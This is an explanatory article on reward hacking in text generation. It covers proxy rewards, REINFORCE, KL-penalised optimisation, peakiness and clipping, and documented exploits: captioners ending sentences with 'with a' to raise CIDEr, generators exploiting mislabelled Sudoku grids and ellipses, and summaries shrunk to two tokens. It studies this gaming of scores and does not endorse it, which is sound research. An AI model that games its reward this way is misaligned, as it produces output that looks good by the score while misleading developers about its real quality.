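# How reward hacking changes the fluency, length and vocabulary of generated text

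## Training a text generator on a score

Reward hacking in text generation occurs when training raises a computed score for a program's output, such as a caption, summary, translation or chatbot reply, without raising the quality that the score stands for. No formula captures whether such a text is good, and asking people to judge every text in a training run costs too much. Developers therefore use a score that a computer can calculate, called a proxy reward, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the program towards texts that earn more of it. The proxy mostly matches real quality on ordinary texts, but where the two differ, training tends to widen the gap. This often causes measurable changes in the text, including longer sentences, more adjectives, repeated phrases and a smaller vocabulary.

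### Next words and whole texts

A text generator writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. After "a brown dog sleeps on a", the token "sofa" might get a probability of 0.3, "bed" 0.2 and "parliament" almost nothing. The generator can draw the next token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding). The chosen token then becomes part of the context for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so the generator defines a probability distribution over texts, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy.

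Text generators usually learn their probabilities through cross-entropy training, which goes through human-written text and, at each position, raises the probability of the word the person used next. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, rewarded whole outputs instead, partly because of a mismatch between training and use that they named exposure bias. During training the model always continues a human-written beginning, but in use it continues its own output. A single odd word can then put it in a context unlike any in the training data, where further errors accumulate.

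The other drawback is that the cross-entropy loss differs from the scores used to test the model. Researchers judged captions and translations by scores such as BLEU, which counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that an output shares with a human version. Such a score cannot replace the cross-entropy loss, because training a neural network requires the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change with a tiny change in each parameter. A count of matching n-grams has no useful slope, since it stays the same while the probabilities shift a little and then jumps when a word changes.

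### The update rule

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, needs only the value of the score and never its slope. For an input *x*, the generator samples a text *y*. The score *r(y)* comes back, training subtracts a baseline *b*, and the parameters θ move according to

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \bigl(r(y)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The second factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the sampled text more probable. Training moves them in that direction if the text scored above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it scored below. If a caption scores 1.2 against a baseline of 0.9, every word in it gets a push of strength 0.3, because there is only one score for the whole text. A word that contributed nothing to the score is therefore reinforced along with the words that raised it. Over many samples these accidents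 average out, leaving a push towards the words, phrases and lengths that go together with above-baseline scores. The rule cannot distinguish a feature that improves the caption from one that improves only the score.

A baseline that does not depend on the sampled text leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because the probabilities of all texts must sum to one. It reduces the noise in the updates and allows them to lower a text's probability. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline the rule would either raise the probability of each text it sampled or leave it unchanged.

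REINFORCE also needs a decent starting model. A random generator choosing among about 10,000 words at every step almost never produces anything worth rewarding, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get the plain algorithm to converge in reasonable time. They started instead from a model trained with cross-entropy. Such a model has a perplexity of about 50, which means it is effectively choosing among roughly 50 words at each step. Reinforcement learning therefore starts here with a generator that already writes passable sentences, and any later oddity of style is a departure from how that generator wrote.

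Image captioning then adopted a simple baseline. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, by Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues at IBM (2016), introduced self-critical training, in which the baseline is the score of the caption that the current model writes for the same image by greedy decoding. Sampled captions that beat the greedy one become more probable, and the others become less probable. This method needs no second network to estimate a normal score, and the baseline rises as the model improves. Rennie and colleagues tested it on MSCOCO, a standard collection of photographs with five human captions each. They trained their simplest captioner on CIDEr, an overlap score that gives rare n-grams more weight, and raised its CIDEr from 90.9 to 106.3.

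The basic self-critical objective contains only the reward. It has no KL penalty, a term that penalizes the policy more the further its distribution moves from the starting model's. Training on human preferences commonly includes this penalty to limit reward hacking.

Current methods for training large language models are closely related to REINFORCE. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a variant that, with one update per batch, reduces to REINFORCE with the group's average score as the baseline. The same paper notes that some recent work omits the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, removed the penalty to allow freer updates and found that this did not cause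 over-optimisation. The effect of removing it probably depends heavily on the reward. Olmo 3 relies heavily on verifiers, which may be harder to exploit than a caption score.

### Four kinds of proxy reward

A score can only respond to what goes into its calculation, so it helps to sort proxy rewards by their inputs.

The first scores used in this line of work measured overlap with human references. BLEU measures what share of the output's n-grams occur in a reference and penalises short outputs. ROUGE-2, from summarisation, measures what share of the reference's two-word sequences occur in the output. Neither metric uses the source photograph or article, so a detail missing from the references gets no credit, whether it is true or false. Word order counts only within an n-gram. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that a summary can therefore contain a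 large amount of invented content and still get a high ROUGE score.

Overlap scores are poor substitutes for one another. Training on one can substantially lower another, which would not happen if both followed quality closely. When Rennie and colleagues trained their captioner on METEOR, another overlap score, METEOR rose from 24.1 to 25.9 while CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5. In Ranzato and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for the cross-entropy model.

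Some rewards measure how well the text matches the input image or article, so they need no human-written caption or summary for comparison. The CLIP score measures the similarity between a picture and a caption using CLIP, a model of images and text. For summaries, a classifier can test whether the article supports each sentence. These scores depend on content and only incidentally on form, so a list of correct nouns may match a photograph about as well as a sentence does. They can also be coarse. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) argues that FactCC, one such summary classifier, gives only a yes or no and therefore cannot distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication.

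Other rewards depend on the success of a downstream task. A second program reads the caption and tries to pick the right photograph out of a set, or generated code passes or fails its tests. These rewards are attractive because they give a clean signal. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports using programmatic checks because every prompt in the training data allowed one, which avoided a learned reward model whose noise might have dominated training. But these rewards score only the outcome, so the text can take any form that produces it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a guess with made-up reasoning.

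Learned judgement is the broadest kind of score. It comes either from a reward model, which is a neural network fitted to judgements of outputs (typically people's choices between pairs of texts), or from a language model acting as the judge. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts that overlap rewards produced text that was not fluent, scores based on meaning reduced the problem, and models of human preference followed. A learned judge can in principle respond to everything a reader cares about, but it also responds to whatever happened to accompany approval in its training data. Wang and colleagues give authoritative tone and formatting as examples.

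The judge's mistakes are hard to find in advance because they may concern texts that the starting model hardly ever writes. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simple mathematical model. Good outputs are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge mistakenly rewards the bad ones. Suppose it scores them at 1, and the starting model writes a bad output once in a thousand times. The judge's mean squared error on the starting model's texts is then only 0.004, and a sample of 100 texts would contain no bad ones about nine times in ten. Yet strong enough optimisation against this judge produces almost nothing but bad outputs.

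### Hacking, drift, fluency and faithfulness

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it stands for, and sometimes while lowering it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal treatment. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and proves that only trivial cases meet this condition when every possible policy is allowed. Practically any useful proxy can therefore be hacked, though a given training run may not have led to hacking.

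Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by two conditions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than the starting model's. The first condition rules out scores that were never sensible. This definition is stricter than the broad one, which also covers a caption model that gains ten points through padding while its captions stay exactly as useful.

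The two parts of quality that matter most here are fluency and faithfulness. Fluency is how far a text reads as well-formed, natural language, whatever it says. Faithfulness is how far it says only what its input supports. Suppose the human reference for a photograph of a brown dog asleep on a red sofa is "a brown dog sleeps on a red sofa". The caption "a brown dog sleeps on a red boat" is fluent but false, while "sofa red dog brown sleeps sofa" is accurate but ungrammatical. The false caption shares seven of its eight words with the reference and four of its five four-word runs, whereas the ungrammatical one doesn't share even a two-word run. A score built on longer n-grams therefore favours the false caption, but a score for match with the image might well favour the ungrammatical one. Both preferences are reasonable given what goes into each calculation, and training on one score or the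 other would push the captions in different directions.

A summary can be true and still be unfaithful to its source. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell, which a summary contradicts if it calls water odourless. Models can also produce unfaithful text without reinforcement learning. Cross-entropy training rewards likely words, and *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) observes that a summary can be likely under the model and still contradict its source. An audit therefore has to measure the starting model's faults before attributing any to the reward.

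Drift is any measurable change in the policy's text away from the starting model or from human references, harmful or not. Four simple statistics pick up much of it:

- Length is the number of words per text, and it moves when a score happens to favour long or short outputs.
- The adjective rate is the number of adjectives per caption or per hundred words, which software counts by labelling each word's part of speech.
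- The unique-word count is the number of different words a model uses over a fixed set of test inputs, so it falls when the model describes many different inputs in the same few terms.
- Repeated n-grams are word runs that occur more than once, a sign of stuttering within a text or of stock phrases across texts.

A shift in fluency, length or vocabulary does not prove reward hacking. Captions may grow longer because they now mention objects they used to leave out. Some drift also comes from the training procedure, whatever the reward is. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English translation model with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, which gives the model nothing to exploit, and got 30.72. Their explanation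 is peakiness, the concentration of probability on the few most likely next words. Sampling mostly draws words that are already likely, and a positive reward makes those words more likely still. In their simulations, distributions became peakier after a single step even under the constant reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed part of this. They moved a translation model to a new kind of text, where it had more to learn. A constant reward again made the distributions peakier, slightly more so than a BLEU reward did, but brought no notable gain over the starting BLEU of 20.35. Training with BLEU rewards and an average-score baseline raised it to 24.53, so the content of the reward does matter when the model can learn from it. If anything, their result strengthens the case against treating drift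 as hacking, since peakiness rose by nearly the same amount whether or not the translations improved, and a separate measure of translation quality was needed to tell the two runs apart.

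## How optimisation changes word frequencies

Training can change a word's frequency in two ways. The reward may favour texts that contain the word, or the training procedure may favour words that were already likely, regardless of the reward. A short calculation gives the size of the reward's effect when training uses a KL penalty.

### The exponential formula

Such training looks for the policy *p* that maximises

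$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where *p*₀ is the starting model and β sets the price of departing from it. The KL divergence is the average of log(*p(y)*/*p*₀*(y)*) over the texts that the policy writes. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

That last fact is enough to find the best policy, as Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows. Define a candidate distribution

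$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for *r(y)* and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when *p* equals *p*\*, so *p*\* is the optimum. Under *p*\*, the probability of a text is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same result with Lagrange multipliers and describes it as an exponential tilting of the starting model. According to Dymetman, control theorists knew the formula by 2007 and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

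If one text scores *d* more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(*d*/β). Only differences in reward matter, and a small β magnifies their effect. When β is zero, the objective is that of plain REINFORCE, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and it doesn't refer to the starting model. The best policy then writes only the highest-scoring text for each input. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A loss of variety is therefore weak evidence that the reward was flawed.

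### A word, an adjective count and a length

The formula gives exact answers for simple statistics if training reaches the optimum and if, among the starting model's texts, the rest of the reward is unrelated to the feature in question.

If texts containing a certain word earn an extra reward of δ, training multiplies the odds of the word (the chance that a text contains it, divided by the chance that it doesn't) by exp(δ/β). For a word that appears in 0.1% of outputs, with a bonus of 0.05 and a β of 0.01, the factor is exp(5), or about 148, and the word ends up in about 13% of outputs. The average reward rises by only about 0.006, so a chart of the reward would hardly show the change. The word's final frequency is very sensitive to β. With a β of 0.05 the word stays below 0.3% of outputs, and with a β of 0.005 it reaches 96%.

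If the number of adjectives per caption follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the usual model for counts of independent events, the probability of *n* adjectives is proportional to λⁿ/*n*!. If each adjective earns a bonus *c*, multiplying this probability by exp(*cn*/β) turns λⁿ into (λ exp(*c*/β))ⁿ, which gives another Poisson distribution with a mean exp(*c*/β) times as large. With a bonus of 0.005 and a β of 0.01, an average of one adjective per caption becomes 1.65. A caption can hold only a limited number of adjectives, so the formula must overstate large increases.

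Optimisation changes length differently, by an amount that depends on how much lengths vary in the starting model. If those lengths follow a normal distribution with variance σ² and each word adds *a* to the reward, the mean rises by *a*σ²/β words and the variance stays the same. With *a* at 0.005 and β at 0.01, captions whose lengths have a standard deviation of 2 words grow by 2 words, while summaries with a standard deviation of 10 words grow by 50. The summaries grow more because the starting model already writes many long ones, so the KL penalty for writing more of them is small.

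Optimisation multiplies probabilities that the starting model already has. A text with zero probability stays at zero, and a text that the policy never samples during training is effectively at zero too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewarding several open language models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B wrote the line in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and still did not afterwards. But when they gave Qwen3-1.7B credit for near misses, measured by the number of edits needed to reach the line, it got to nearly 50%. A reward for partial resemblance can therefore lead a policy step by step to phrases that its starting model hardly ever wrote.

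### Peakiness

Under a constant reward, exp(*r*/β) is the same for every text and cancels out, so the optimum is the starting model. But when Choshen and colleagues trained with a constant reward, the distributions became peakier.

REINFORCE can make a likely word more likely even when the alternative earns the same reward. Suppose a policy chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and gets a reward of 1 for either. Sampling the likely word raises its score (the number that goes into the softmax) by a small amount, while sampling the unlikely word lowers the likely word's score by nine times as much. These changes cancel on average, but nine updates in ten raise the likely word's score. Real training visits any one context only a few times, so the policy may never sample the unlikely word there, and the larger correction may never happen.

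Choshen and colleagues took 10,000 next-word distributions from a real translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and applied a single REINFORCE step with a constant reward to each. The average entropy, which falls as probability concentrates on fewer tokens, dropped from 2.9 to 2.85.

They also ran long simulations with an informative reward, which gave 2 for the correct token, 1 for any of the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for the rest. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps, so the policy almost always chose the same token, though not necessarily the correct one. The correct token became the most likely within that time only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In their full translation system, where entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, the correct token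 started outside the top three in about half of the contexts. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly helps where the starting model is already nearly right.

To test whether peakiness explains the gains, Kiegeland and Kreutzer varied it directly by changing the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution from which training draws its samples. On the kind of text the model already knew, a higher temperature roughly halved the rise in the probability of the ten most likely words, from 11.5% to 6.1%, while BLEU barely changed (34.15 instead of 34.24). The higher temperature also helped correct tokens climb from low ranks, which had looked nearly impossible in the earlier simulations.

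On this familiar text, the best reward gained only about half a BLEU point, which may be why a constant reward did about as well as an informative one in the earlier experiment. On the new kind of text, informative rewards raised BLEU by up to 4.5 points with one sample per sentence, and 6.7 with a method that compared five. Kiegeland and Kreutzer have the stronger evidence on whether peakiness explains better translations, because they changed one while largely holding the other constant.

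### Drift from the algorithm

Clipping gives current algorithms another bias of this sort. GRPO and its predecessor PPO often take several update steps on the same batch of samples, and they stop raising a token's probability once it has risen by more than, say, 20% since sampling. A similar limit applies to decreases. A token with a probability of 0.95 cannot rise by 20%, so the upper limit never affects it, but a token at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens and makes the distribution more peaked, while the lower limit protects rare tokens from further decreases.

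Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolated this bias in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* by training models with random rewards. With both clipping limits at 20%, the upper limit had the larger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. In an untrained network, whose next-token probabilities are nearly equal, entropy stayed roughly constant. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes the effect of clipped training on random rewards as mainly a change in entropy.

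Informative rewards also reduce entropy. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under true ones. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports a steady fall in the entropy of the first token, which was much lower after training on high-reward samples than on low-reward ones. The outputs became less varied in meaning and style too. In image captioning, such a loss of variety appears as a smaller vocabulary.

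The drift can go in either direction. Clay and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 on random rewards with 10,000 varied prompts, and its entropy rose until its scores on every test collapsed. With only 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly and accuracy on school mathematics dropped from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge and instruction following stayed largely intact.

Training with random rewards can look successful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a case in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The review lists clipping, test problems leaked into the training data and the strength of the model as competing explanations, and leaves the question open. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues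 (2026) showed that the starting model matters by training two checkpoints of one model on identical texts with identical random rewards. The checkpoint saved later in the model's original training gained 13.7 points on average, and the earlier one gained 2.9.

Even a perfect reward would not prevent drift of this kind. Researchers can measure it directly by repeating the run with a constant or random reward and the same starting model, prompts and settings. A control run on a different model would be of little use, because results vary so much between models. Even with a well-matched control, subtracting one run's drift from the other's gives only a rough estimate of the reward's effect, because the reward and the algorithm may interact.

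### Why fluency and faithfulness separate

The exponential formula also covers qualities that play no part in calculating the reward. Let *f(y)* be any property of a text, for instance 1 if it is fluent and 0 if it isn't. Differentiating the average of *f* at the optimum gives

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[f]=\mathrm{Cov}_{p^*}(f,r)$$

As the penalty weakens, the average of *f* rises if *f* is positively correlated with the reward across the policy's current texts, and falls if the correlation is negative. This applies even to qualities that the reward leaves out.

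In this small example, fluency and faithfulness move in opposite directions. The photograph again shows a brown dog asleep on a red sofa, and the human reference is "a brown dog sleeps on a red sofa". The overlap reward is the share of a caption's two-word sequences that occur in the reference. The image-match reward is the share of a caption's words that name something visible in the photograph. The starting probabilities are invented, and β is 0.2.

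| Caption | Fluent | Faithful | Starting probability | Overlap reward | Probability after overlap training | Image-match reward | Probability after image-match training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a brown dog naps on a red couch | yes | yes | 70% | 0.57 | 45.4% | 0.63 | 51.7% |
| a brown dog sleeps on a red boat | yes | no | 20% | 0.86 | 54.2% | 0.50 | 7.9% |
| sofa red dog brown sleeps sofa | no | yes | 8% | 0 | 0.3% | 1.00 | 38.5% |
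| boat red dog brown sleeps boat | no | no | 2% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 | 1.8% |

Training on overlap raises the share of fluent captions from 90% to nearly 100% but lowers the share of faithful ones from 78% to 46%. The true caption loses three of its seven matches for using harmless synonyms, while the false one loses only one for putting the dog on a boat. Training on image match raises the faithful share to 90% but lowers the fluent share to 60%. Words such as "a" and "on" name nothing visible, so a grammatical sentence scores lower than a bare list. The same arithmetic applies to real rewards, although they are less crude.

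The covariance is calculated over the texts the policy currently produces, so its sign can change during training. At first, optimising a score might raise faithfulness by removing garbled captions that also happen to be false. Once those are gone, the remaining captions may be either true paraphrases or false near-copies of the reference, and optimising the same score then lowers faithfulness by favouring the near-copies. This is one way a proxy that correlates with quality early in training can later reduce it.

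A KL penalty probably protects fluency better than faithfulness. A good starting model gives garbled text a very low probability. If a garbled caption starts out a billion times less likely than a normal one, it needs a reward advantage of about 21β to become equally likely, where β is the weight of the penalty. A fluent falsehood that starts out ten times less likely than the truth needs only 2.3β.

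### Accidental correlations in learned rewards

In the toy example, the correlations follow from the definition of each score. A learned reward picks up its correlations from data, and some are accidents of who labelled which examples. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) deliberately introduced such a correlation to see how it affected training. Their generator had to complete partly filled Sudoku grids, which a program can check, and the reward came from a classifier trained on a million labelled grids. These included 500 invalid grids labelled as valid, which were the only grids in the data that ended in a 7.

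The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was tested on. During reinforcement learning, the share of outputs ending in 7 rose to about 85%, and fewer than 15% of outputs were valid. A generator trained with cross-entropy on the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right. The wrong labels made up 0.05% of the data and did little harm except under reinforcement learning.

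The translation experiments used a correlation that was already in the data. Experts had marked the errors in a set of Chinese–English translations, and a model learned from these marks to predict whether each word was free of error. The experts had found no error in 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."). After a translation model was trained with the first model's predictions as its reward, more than three quarters of its sampled translations contained an ellipsis. Its BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the model trained with cross-entropy.

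In another run the policy favoured the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the annotated tokens but was nearly always marked as correct. The policy wrote that countries had been able to "conduct the evidence" of a virus. In yet another run the phrase "in accordance with" became common. Which word the policy favours seems to depend on small differences between trained reward models, so a list of suspect words drawn up in advance would probably miss it. The word "goblin", which became strangely frequent in one chat assistant's replies, would also have been hard to guess.

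A learned reward can also be inaccurate on kinds of text that were rare in its training data. Pang and colleagues trained a German–English translator on BLEURT, a learned score of translation quality, and the score rose from 63.9 to 65.5. But only 0.02% of the translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, and BLEURT did not penalise repetition. Among translations of long sentences, those in which over 40% of three-word runs were repeats had an average score of 42.7, slightly higher than the 42.3 for those with under 20%. Repetition in the long translations increased during training, and a stronger KL penalty did not remove it.

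In one experiment, a policy was rewarded for writing summaries that agreed with their source articles, as judged by a classifier trained on no summary shorter than seven tokens. More than 90% of the resulting summaries were at most two tokens long. Summaries this short can hardly contradict an article, so the policy could be faithful while conveying almost nothing.

These experiments show that such failures can happen, but Pang and colleagues leave open how easily they arise in ordinary training. For the Sudoku runs, they chose the KL weight that gave the highest reward, which makes exploitation more likely. This concern applies less to the translation runs on the expert error marks, which used a fixed weight of 0.1. They recommend training the reward model on fresh human judgements of the policy's latest outputs, though the cost may limit how often developers can do this. Strengthening the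 KL penalty instead would keep the policy closer to a model trained with cross-entropy, and such models can also give high probability to repetitive or overly short texts.

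## Captions rewarded for word overlap

Captioners trained with CIDEr as the reward used a smaller vocabulary. Some broke off in the middle of a phrase, and many mentioned more objects that were not in the picture. For several years, self-critical training with this reward was the usual last step in building a captioner. The networks were small by current standards and learned mostly from MSCOCO, so their figures are historical, and a large model might react differently to the same reward.

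### How CIDEr scores a caption

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how close a caption comes to what most people would write about a picture. They kept this apart from the question of which caption people like best, because the two often have different answers. The calculation has four steps:

1. List every run of one, two, three and four words in the caption, and do the same for each human reference.
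2. Give each run a weight, which is its count in the text times log(*N*/*d*). Here *N* is the number of images in the dataset and *d* is the number whose references contain the run. With 100,000 images, a run that turns up for half of them has a rarity factor of 0.7, and one that turns up for 100 of them has a factor of 6.9.
3. For each run length, treat the weights as a vector and take the cosine between the caption's vector and each reference's. The cosine is 1 if the two texts have the same runs in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.
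4. Average over the references, then over the four run lengths.

The rarity factor appears in both vectors, so a match on the rarer run adds about a hundred times as much to the cosine's numerator as a match on the common one. Runs that appear in only one of the two texts add nothing to the numerator but increase the denominator, so omissions and additions both lower the score.

Vedantam and colleagues expected people to game the score. They had noticed that a caption could sometimes gain by repeating safe words over a long sentence, and they proposed a hardened version, CIDEr-D:

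$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n=\frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-(l_c-l_j)^2/2\sigma^2}\;\frac{\min(g_c,g_j)\cdot g_j}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

Here *g_c* and *g_j* are the vectors for the caption and the *j*-th of *m* references, and *l_c* and *l_j* are their lengths in words. The minimum stops a caption from getting credit for a run more times than the run appears in the reference. The exponential is the length term. With σ at 6, it lowers the similarity by 5% for a caption two words shorter or longer than the reference, and by 39% for one six words off. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which describes the benchmark's evaluation server, adopted this version, and Rennie and colleagues used it as a reward. Papers usually multiply the result by a further 100, so Rennie and colleagues' CIDEr of 106.3 means an average similarity of about 0.106.

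CIDEr did well as a measure of captions. On one dataset, it gave the higher score to the caption that people found closer to the references in 82% of pairs, compared with 90% agreement for a separate set of human judgements. But the captions in that test came from people and five early captioning systems, and none of the systems had been trained to raise CIDEr.

### Broken endings

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) examined captions produced by self-critical training with CIDEr as the reward. One caption read "a tall building with a clock tower with a" and scored 160.1, far above the model's average. Another ended "on a skateboard on a" and scored 146.5.

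Such a tail can raise a caption's score. Suppose the caption so far is "a dog sleeps on a sofa". Four of the five references read "a brown dog sleeps on a red sofa", and the fifth adds "with a cushion". The table gives the similarity for two-word runs only, with every run weighted equally and the length term included.

| Caption | Against the four short references | Against the long reference | Average of all five |
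|---|---|---|---|
| a dog sleeps on a sofa | 0.480 | 0.300 | 0.444 |
| a dog sleeps on a sofa with a | 0.429 | 0.527 | 0.448 |
| a dog sleeps on a sofa with a cushion | 0.395 | 0.635 | 0.443 |
| a dog sleeps on a sofa with a pillow | 0.395 | 0.529 | 0.422 |

The unfinished caption scores highest. Its ending, "with a", matches two word sequences in the long reference and brings the caption closer in length to all five references, which outweighs the mismatches with the other four. Adding a noun lowers the score, even if the noun is correct. Real rarity weights would change these numbers, because a correct rare noun would raise the score more than it does here and a wrong one would lower it more. But a captioner needs to know very little about a picture to guess "with a", and even this small advantage is enough to influence REINFORCE training over many samples.

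A person rejects the fragment because it stops in the wrong place, but this calculation doesn't depend on where a caption stops. The supplement to *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* reports the same problem and a fix. A captioner finishes each caption by producing an end marker. When the reward ignored the marker, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" dominated the gains, despite the safeguards in CIDEr-D. The problem disappeared when the reward counted the marker as a word. Human captions almost never end in "a", so a sequence such as "a" followed by the marker rarely matches them, and the fragment misses the credit that a proper ending would get. Guo and colleagues' reward may have left the marker out, though their paper doesn't discuss it.

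Guo and colleagues found that 46.4% of their plain captioner's captions had broken endings after self-critical training, compared with none after cross-entropy training. A second model used attention, which weights parts of the photograph differently for each word, and 43.7% of its captions had broken endings. The researchers then deleted these endings and scored the captions again.

| | Plain captioner | Captioner with attention |
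|---|---|---|
| CIDEr after cross-entropy training | 89.8 | 95.1 |
| CIDEr after self-critical training | 101.8 | 105.7 |
| CIDEr with the broken endings deleted | 96.1 | 100.8 |
| Share of the gain that the endings supplied | 47.5% | 46.2% |
| METEOR at the same three stages | 24.2, 24.6, 23.9 | 24.8, 25.2, 24.1 |

Nearly half of the improvement in CIDEr came from uninformative words. These words accounted for all of the improvement in METEOR, where the repaired captions scored slightly below those of the cross-entropy models. On BLEU and ROUGE, the repaired captions kept part of their lead.

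To prevent the broken endings, Guo and colleagues restricted which words the captioner could choose during training. At each step, it could choose only a word that, with the previous three, formed a four-word run occurring at least five times in the training captions. This cut the average number of choices from more than 9,000 to 56. The broken endings vanished, and CIDEr was 96.7 for the plain captioner and 102.0 with attention, slightly above the repaired scores.

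A looser constraint worked even better. It replaced the list of runs with a small language model trained on the same captions, and excluded only words to which that model gave a very low probability. The attention captioner then reached a CIDEr of 105.9 with no broken endings, matching the unconstrained version, which had them. Broken endings were therefore an easy way to get a high CIDEr, but not the only way. The comparison is imperfect because the constrained models also learned from the best of ten sampled captions at each step, which may have helped them independently of the constraint.

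Ten volunteers compared the attention captioner with its four-word-constrained version on 200 images. They preferred the constrained caption in 400 judgements and the unconstrained one in 251, and called the two about equal in 349. The preference is clear, though perhaps smaller than the number of broken sentences would suggest. The constrained model was also less repetitive across images. Although it could only recombine runs of words that people had written, on average 77.8% of its captions did not occur in the training data, against 59.3% for the unconstrained model. On the benchmark's online server, where the references are hidden, the unconstrained model still had the higher CIDEr, 109.3 against 104.7, even though 72.7% of its captions had broken endings. The ranking by CIDEr was therefore the reverse of the volunteers' preference.

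Human ratings from another experiment suggest that training on overlap scores improved captions overall. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), people rated captions for 492 images. They judged 38% of the cross-entropy model's captions to be at least "okay", and a significantly higher share of captions from a model trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. They judged 87% of captions written by people to be at least "okay".

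In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also tested SPICE, which compares graphs of the objects, attributes and relations in the caption and the references, with almost no regard for sentence form. Training on SPICE alone produced long, ungrammatical captions. One caption, for a photograph of a fire engine, began "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and kept adding streets and buses until it reached the limit of 30 tokens. When they added CIDEr to SPICE with equal weight, the repetition largely went away, and raters preferred the results to those of the four-score mixture by about four percentage points. So CIDEr can protect fluency when the alternative is a reward that ignores it, presumably because its longer runs and its length term lower the scores of rambling captions.

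The length term penalizes a five-word difference in length equally whether the reference has ten words or fifty. According to *CIDEr-R* (2021), a captioner trained with this term learns to repeat words to match the length of its references. CIDEr-R relaxes the length term for long references and adds a separate penalty for repetition.

Li and Chen (2020) used the term "reward hacking" in *Learning Compact Reward for Image Captioning* to explain why captioners trained on word-overlap scores write captions that don't sound human. One of their examples is "a bunch of donuts on a table with doughnuts". The second spelling tells a reader nothing new, but it might match a reference caption that the first doesn't.

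### A smaller vocabulary

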